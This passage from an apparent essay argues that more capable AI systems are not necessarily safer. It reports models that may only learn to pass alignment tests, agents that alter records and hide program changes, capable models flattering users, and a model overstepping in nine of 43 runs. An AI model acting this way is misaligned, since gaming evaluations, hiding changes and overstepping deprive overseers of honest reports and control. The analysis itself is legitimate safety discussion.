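The results may also overstate how well the models behave. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has only taught them to do well on alignment tests. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. A model that understands people's intentions well also understands what an evaluator hopes to see. The blog post that reports progress on blackmail also describes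 four new kinds of failure, with examples such as altering records and hiding a change to a program.

Understanding an intention is also different from acting on it. The CoinRun agent could not have understood what its designers wanted, but even a more capable agent with the same training would have had no reason to prefer the coin. Employees sometimes know exactly what their employer wants and do something else. In the 2024 study of safety benchmarks, more capable models showed more knowledge of ethics but also flattered users more. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, although it was among the most capable models anyone had tested.

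The optimists are probably right that greater capability reduces accidents caused by misunderstanding, which account for a large share of the everyday harm that agents do. The argument is much weaker for wrong objectives and wrongly learned goals, because greater capability mainly makes a system better at pursuing them.

Even a real improvement in behaviour may not reduce total harm, because people give more capable systems more important work. The fall from 25% to 0.8% is a factor of about 31. If a company responds by moving its agent from drafting emails to managing payroll, and a mistake there does 100 times as much damage, the expected harm per task more than triples.
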